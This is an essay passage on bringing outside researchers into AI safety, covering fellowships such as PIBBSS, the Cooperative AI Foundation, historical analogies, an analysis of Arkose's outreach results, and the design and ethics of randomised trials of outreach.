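Principles of Intelligence, formerly PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), runs a fellowship for people with expertise in other kinds of intelligent systems. Since 2022 it has brought researchers from fields such as neuroscience, physics, economics and law into AI safety for about three months, each with a mentor already working in the area. Its founders reasoned that brains, ecosystems and markets also behave in purposeful ways that nobody designed in detail, so the people who study them may have useful tools. Most fellows are doctoral students or recent graduates, not professors.

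One notable result came from a longer programme for affiliates. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, worked with colleagues to study what a language model must represent to predict the next word, using a theory of prediction from physics. Suppose a hidden machine switches between three states and you see only the symbols it prints. The best you can do is assign a probability to each state and update all three after every symbol. For some machines, plotting every combination of probabilities you might reach produces a fractal. The team trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, on the printed symbols alone and found the same fractal in its internal activity.

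They presented the work at NeurIPS in 2024 and founded an organisation called Simplex to continue it. If the method works on large models, it might help people read how a model represents its situation, but that would not yet let them detect a dangerous intention. Shai had started the project on a grant from elsewhere, so the programme was not solely responsible for it. Most evidence about the fellowship's effects comes from its organisers, and nobody seems to have compared its fellows with rejected applicants.

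The Cooperative AI Foundation recruits through a subject that many academics already find interesting. It grew out of a 2020 proposal by the political scientist Allan Dafoe and colleagues that AI researchers study how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. The foundation launched in 2021 with a $15 million commitment from one philanthropic organisation. It has since supported a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under the game theorist Vincent Conitzer, run research contests at NeurIPS and held summer schools. In 2025 it published a long report, with dozens of co-authors, on the dangers of many AI agents interacting.

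A game theorist can join this community without accepting any of the six steps in Carlsmith's argument, because cooperation between selfish agents is a respectable research problem regardless of AI risk. At the London workshop, Conitzer used game theory to propose tests that an AI system can't tell apart from real use, which bears directly on loss of control. Other work on cooperation may have little to do with loss of control. Because the subject appeals to researchers anyway, it is also harder to know how much of the research would have happened without the foundation's money.

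### Choices and their costs

The cases of mirror life and nanotechnology suggest doing the technical work before seeking publicity, because scientists can find the mistakes in a 300-page analysis but can't properly check an idea they first meet in a magazine. But when a small group reviews a danger privately, its members also decide what the question is, and specialists who learn of it on publication day may suspect that the discussion is over. The editors of *Climatic Change* found a sensible compromise by printing Crutzen's critics alongside his essay. Advocates of AI risk can no longer keep the general idea quiet, but they could still work on a new claim privately, pay an expert who doubts it to write a reply, and publish both together.

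A separate meeting lets people skip the introductions and say what they think. The Seoul workshop was off the record by default, according to its event page, so a professor could admit doubts without seeing them published. But outsiders can't check what the experts said, and a talk there earns a young academic little credit. Workshops at existing conferences are easier to scrutinize and earn more credit. They can also draw in researchers who happen to be attending, as could the 2016 ICML workshop supported by the Puerto Rico grants. FAR.AI often holds separate events the day before a big conference, which saves machine learning researchers a journey but doesn't help economists or biologists, who wouldn't be at NeurIPS anyway.

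Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, is a good model for organisers who want to attract senior people. Its chief promoter, Henry Manne, ran seminars lasting several weeks that taught economics to law professors and later to judges. By 1990, 40 per cent of American federal judges had attended one. He also ran a fellowship for economists who wanted a law degree, and 16 of its 33 fellows found academic jobs. Conservative foundations contributed at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989 and helped to place programmes inside the most prestigious law schools. This put pressure on other schools to follow. Muehlhauser notes that the field offered many easy discoveries to the first people who entered it. That may have mattered more than the seminars, and it may not be true of alignment.

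Senior researchers have more influence but rarely have three free months. Junior researchers have the time but need jobs afterward. Funding has to suit the group being recruited. The Puerto Rico projects received about $60,000 a year on average, which Open Philanthropy estimated was less than the cost of one graduate student, so a professor could hardly have redirected a laboratory's research with it. Relying on one famous researcher is also risky, since research on the deaths of eminent scientists suggests that outsiders may hesitate to challenge a leader.

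Organisers also have to decide whom to let in. Broad membership brings in more people but also relabelled work, as the 2015 grants showed. Being selective builds trust, and Lim thought it made people at the London workshop more willing to talk to a stranger. Only about 15 per cent of the applicants from Lim's fellowship got in. But the application asked about people's interest in alignment and what they hoped to gain, and an expert who thinks the problem is misconceived probably won't fill in that form, so an organiser who wants such experts has to invite them by name.

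Bioethics shows that a community drawn from many fields can gain wide influence, and that the established experts may resent it. In the 1960s and 1970s American doctors mostly neglected the ethical questions that new treatments raised, so theologians, philosophers and lawyers took them up, with perhaps $10 million to $20 million from foundations and other funders. In 1972 none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84 per cent of schools did, and many taught from the newcomers' textbooks. Many doctors were annoyed that people without medical training had become the authorities on medical decisions. Computer scientists could make the same complaint about philosophers and forecasters defining the dangers of AI. The doctors' experience suggests that computer scientists would have more influence over how those dangers are defined if they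 joined early.

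## Judging whether outreach worked and whether it was fair

Organisers of workshops, fellowships and one-to-one calls usually judge them by asking participants what they thought. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviewed what 17 AI safety training programmes had published about their results. None had compared its participants with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims. Arkose, a small non-profit that tried to reach more experienced researchers, published more than most but had no comparison group either.

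### What to measure

The table runs from the weakest evidence of success to the strongest.

| Outcome | What the organiser can ask or check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Was the conversation worth your time? | People can enjoy a conversation that changes nothing |
| Stated belief | How likely do you think this outcome is? | People may want to please whoever is asking |
| Stated intention | Do you plan to work on this? | Many plans come to nothing |
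| Action months later | Has the person started a project or taken on a student? | They might have done it anyway |
| Valuable research that would not otherwise have happened | How do independent raters judge the work of people who had the conversation and of similar people who did not? | Slow, expensive and rare |

A published refutation of the case for AI risk belongs in the bottom row as much as a new safety method does.

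Many organisers ask people whether an event changed their views, but this is a poor way to find out. In 2017 a polling firm asked Alabama voters whether allegations of sexual misconduct made them more or less likely to support the Senate candidate Roy Moore, and 29 per cent said "more likely". Graham and Coppock (2021) argue in *Asking About Attitude Change* that people answering such questions often report how much they support something, not how far their support has changed. When they compared such answers with the results of randomised experiments, the self-reports pointed in the opposite direction in 12 of 20 comparisons. *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)* does not change this count.

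Instead of asking people how information changed their views, Graham and Coppock recommend asking what they think now and what they would have thought if they had not learned it. The answers gave the wrong direction of change in only three of the 20 comparisons. The participants were judging American politics, but a researcher who says a call "accelerated" their involvement in AI safety may likewise mean only that they approve of AI safety.

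Intentions are a slightly better measure of whether outreach worked. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) combined 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions. Intentions rose by an average of 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36, so roughly half of the effect carried over to behaviour. Redirecting a laboratory is probably harder than most behaviour that psychologists study. None of Gates's interviewees who were open to alignment research later reported doing anything new at work.

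### What Arkose's numbers show

Vael Gates founded Arkose after the 97 interviews, to talk to professors, doctoral students and industry researchers with experience in machine learning. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff spoke to 311 professionals. They emailed invitations to 200 to 500 people a week, and 2.3 per cent responded. Other organisations referred some of the people they spoke to. A call lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96 per cent of people had only one. The caller introduced the risks, discussed research close to the person's own and suggested funding, jobs or contacts. Arkose judged that 46 per cent of the people it reached by email had known nothing about AI safety beforehand.

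*Arkose is closing* reports that 78 per cent of those who gave feedback said the call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. But only 52 per cent, about 162 people, gave feedback, so about 126 people reported this effect. If the call helped none of the people who didn't give feedback, it helped 41 per cent of everyone Arkose spoke to. If it helped all of them, the figure would be 89 per cent. Even 41 per cent may be too high, because Arkose relied on people to report how the call had affected them.

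"Accelerated" usually meant a modest gain. Arkose had feedback from 115 people when it wrote an earlier funding application. The most common answer, chosen by 42 people, was a gain of one to three months. Three others said their direction had changed so much that they couldn't put a number on it. Arkose considered one to three months "a great outcome" for a professor, and it may be, if little time remains before AI becomes dangerous. But it is a much smaller claim than having recruited someone who would otherwise have stayed away.

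The application also describes a six-month follow-up, to which twelve people had replied. Five had applied for new jobs because of the call, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. These three are the closest thing in Arkose's published record to the bottom row of the table, but the result relies on their own judgment of what they would have done without the call, and nobody seems to have rated the research. Dividing three by the 223 people Arkose had called by then would not give a fair success rate, because some of them were probably not yet due for a follow-up.

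Arkose put its running cost at about $1,000 per call. The two grants it listed, both from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, came to $693,000. If it spent all of that and nothing else, it spent about $2,200 per call, or $5,500 for each person who reported acceleration, although the money also paid for a public website and setting up the organisation. That would be good value if a few professors redirected their laboratories because of a call, but not if most of them were already moving into the field.

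Arkose closed for lack of funding, but this is weak evidence about whether its calls worked. Several funders had said it was close to their bar, but they gave little or no explanation for turning it down. When a reader asked why, a staff member suggested that funders might have feared that poor outreach would put senior people off, but called this "just a guess".

### A better test

The obvious improvement is a control group. An organiser could invite researchers to a call, then randomly assign those who accept to have it now or in six months. After six months, the organiser would count how many people in each group had taken a research step, such as starting a project or submitting a proposal.

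Suppose 15 per cent would take such a step anyway and the call raises this to 25 per cent. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 247

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. The middle bracket measures how much the outcomes vary by chance, and the 0.10 is the difference between the groups. Because that difference is squared, small effects take many more people to detect. Detecting a rise from 15 to 20 per cent would take about 900 people in each group.

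A trial with two groups of roughly 250 people needs about 500 participants. At a response rate of 2.3 per cent, that requires about 21,700 invitations, even if every response leads to a call. Arkose would have needed between ten months and two years to send that many. AI Impacts contacted fewer people for its 2023 survey, so a single trial could involve inviting most of the researchers worth contacting.

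Many responses may not become calls. At a 2.3 per cent response rate, even 200 invitations a week from Arkose over the 18 months would have produced about 360 responses, but only 179 calls came from direct emails. The response rate also fell from 2.9 to 1.7 per cent after Gates handed over to a new director. Arkose thought this was partly because it had already written to the most promising people, which would happen in a trial too.

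Randomising the invitations would mean nobody has to wait, but detecting an effect could require about 380,000 people in each group. If only 2.3 per cent of invited people respond, a ten-point effect on them becomes a difference of 0.23 points across everyone invited.

Delaying some people's calls is fairer than turning them away, but some may lose interest while they wait, which would make the calls look more effective than they were. Sending them a reading list would reduce this problem, though the trial would then compare calls with reading. Once the second group has had its calls, there is also no group left without calls to compare against, and good research often takes longer than six months.

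Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes perhaps the closest existing trial, which tested one-hour advice calls about careers helping animals. The organisation randomly chose 68 of 134 applicants to be offered a call, and 62 took it up. Six months later, the invited group looked better on some measures of career change, but not on attitudes. However, more people had dropped out of the control group, so the remaining participants were no longer a fair comparison. A reanalysis found effects of similar size, none of them statistically significant.

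The organisers also compared people's jobs on LinkedIn, which didn't require anyone to answer a survey. An AI safety trial could similarly check publications, grants and students' thesis topics. If it relied on a form that only 52 per cent completed, it would need nearly twice as many participants, and its results might still be biased.

Someone other than the person who made the calls should judge the quality of the research. Raters should see work from both groups without names or acknowledgements, and shouldn't know who had a call. The organiser could also remove any opening paragraph about AI risk, then ask raters which danger the work would reduce and whether the result holds up. Some raters should be sceptics. The organiser should publish the scoring rules before anyone sees the data, so that nobody can choose a flattering outcome afterwards.

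Valuable research is so rare that one organisation probably can't use it as the main outcome. If a call raised the share of people who produce such research from 1 to 2 per cent, a trial would need about 2,300 people per group, and about 200,000 invitations, to detect the change. Organisations could pool their results or settle for measuring earlier steps.

Academics will take part in randomised trials if they want what is on offer. *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?* (Ginther, Currie and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a mentoring workshop that its organisers had designed as a randomised trial. A later analysis, *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?* (Ginther and Na, 2021), found that women who received the mentoring had 1.6 more publications before tenure and three more co-authors than the control group. But those women wanted to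 advance in a field they had already chosen, whereas a sceptic has little reason to join a waiting list for outreach on AI risk.

Thomas-Walters proposes an easier test for workshops and fellowships that turn people away. They would compare applicants who were just accepted with those who just missed out, checking 18 months later who works full-time on AI safety. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS research fellowship, objected in the comments to randomising places, because AGI may be only a few years away and weaker fellows would waste the time of scarce mentors. His objection gives some reason to avoid a lottery, but it doesn't apply to Thomas-Walters's proposal, which uses decisions that programmes have already made.

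### How outreach fails

Organisers can easily mistake polite agreement for success. An expert may call the conversation fascinating, rate it highly and never think about it again. The organiser can catch this by asking the expert at the end for one specific next step, then checking later whether it happened.

Relabelled projects are easy to mistake for successful outreach. A professor who adds a sentence about AI risk to an existing proposal will count as a new safety researcher in almost any survey. Comparing the proposal with the professor's last three papers would often show whether the research itself has changed.

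Lasting dismissal may be the most serious of these failures, and the usual surveys can't detect it. In 2023, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving asked people working on global catastrophic risks, or likely to do so, what had most influenced their careers. Asya, who works on the foundation's grants, writes in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that 60 per cent named a programme or organisation her team was funding. This is good evidence that such programmes matter to people who stay, but someone who went to a bad workshop and decided the field was silly would never have received the survey. Asya accepts that outreach can misrepresent ideas and alienate people who would otherwise have been sympathetic, though she thinks the benefits have been much larger.

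Arkose told funders that a few people had found its calls "actively unhelpful" and that it thought such cases were rare. But most people an organisation contacts never have a call. In the trial above, about 21,200 people would ignore the invitation, and the hope is that 25 extra people would take a research step. If the email made 1 per cent of those who ignored it think less of AI safety, that would be more than 200 people. This may not outweigh the benefit, since a moment's irritation matters far less than a new research project, but nobody has measured this effect. A separate organisation could measure it by surveying invited and uninvited researchers a year later, without mentioning the email.

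### Choosing arguments for truth or for effect

An advocate who learns which messages work will be tempted to use them even when they aren't the best reasons. Arkose adapted its calls to each listener. It often told researchers that AI safety was a serious field, with work published at top conferences and supported by funders, and it discussed open funds with professors. This information was true and useful to someone deciding whether to start a project, but it isn't evidence that AI is dangerous. A professor attracted mainly by the money is also likely to relabel existing work as AI safety.

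Advocates have good reasons to adapt the argument to the audience. Experts can test claims from their own field, so a relevant example makes an advocate's mistakes easier to spot. Giving everyone the same lecture would waste time on steps they already accept or can't judge. Explaining an idea in the listener's own terms also avoids misunderstandings caused by unfamiliar jargon, and it isn't manipulation.

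The case against choosing arguments to suit the expert is partly mathematical. Suppose an advocate has five independent arguments, each with a 60 per cent chance of convincing a particular expert if the danger is real and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. If the advocate picks one at random and it convinces the expert, that is evidence of the danger with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the advocate instead works out beforehand which arguments the expert will find convincing and presents one of those, the ratio falls to about 1.2, because the chance that at least one such argument exists is 99 per cent if the danger is real and 83 per cent if it isn't. The expert hears the same words in both cases, so unless they know how the advocate chose the argument, they will change their mind too much.

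Advocates can avoid most of this problem by adapting their arguments to what the expert can judge rather than to what the expert will like. The advice to talk to libertarians about censorship and to conservatives about extinction is therefore risky, even if every statement is true. An advocate who follows it should at least tell each group about the other worries and say which one matters most to the advocate. Mentioning the arguments that other experts found weak also helps, because it restores some of the information lost when the advocate chose what to present.

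### What to tell the expert, and what to record

Field told survey participants before they began that they would answer questions about AI safety concepts and read an excerpt from "an AI threat model or related material". The consent form named the organiser and the fellowship behind the project, and Field discloses in the paper that the fellowship funded the work. Gates did not mention AI safety when inviting people to be interviewed. A researcher studying opinion can reasonably withhold details that might influence the answers, but the interviews also presented the case for concern, so participants got more than they had agreed to.

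An advocate's invitation should state the real subject of the conversation, the result the advocate wants and who funds the work. Arkose named its funder in a public FAQ, but an expert who learns this only after a call may wonder what else the advocate has left out. Being paid to worry about AI doesn't make someone wrong, and the expert can decide how much the funding matters.

Advocates should also tell experts about the risk to their careers. *Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* argues that a mid-career move into the field can be rational even if it will probably fail, but that nobody has the data to say how often such moves succeed. An advocate who encourages a tenured biologist to change direction should say so, because the biologist takes most of the risk.

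Fair outreach also presents counterarguments. Before the Harvard event with Nate Soares, Greg Kestin collected objections from colleagues inside and outside academia and from people in AI safety. For example, he asked whether language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that this discussion may explain why two of the self-described experts became less worried.

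The event also made people more confident in their estimates, by an average of 0.30 points on a five-point scale and by 0.80 among those who had known only a little about the subject. Soares and Kestin take this as a sign of greater clarity. But an hour of fluent talk could equally have made newcomers more confident without making their views clearer. Asking people to write down the strongest objection to their new view would help distinguish these explanations.

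Finally, advocates should record how talking to experts changes their own views. Gates wrote of having "learned a lot about gaps in my models" from the 97 interviews, but didn't list those gaps. Before each conversation, an advocate could write down their estimate of the risk and the step in the argument they find weakest, then note afterwards any argument they dropped and any change in the estimate. Organisations could publish these notes, with the experts' permission, next to their figures on how many people they had influenced. If an advocate's views haven't changed at all after conversations with 50 specialists, a funder should ask whether the advocate was listening.
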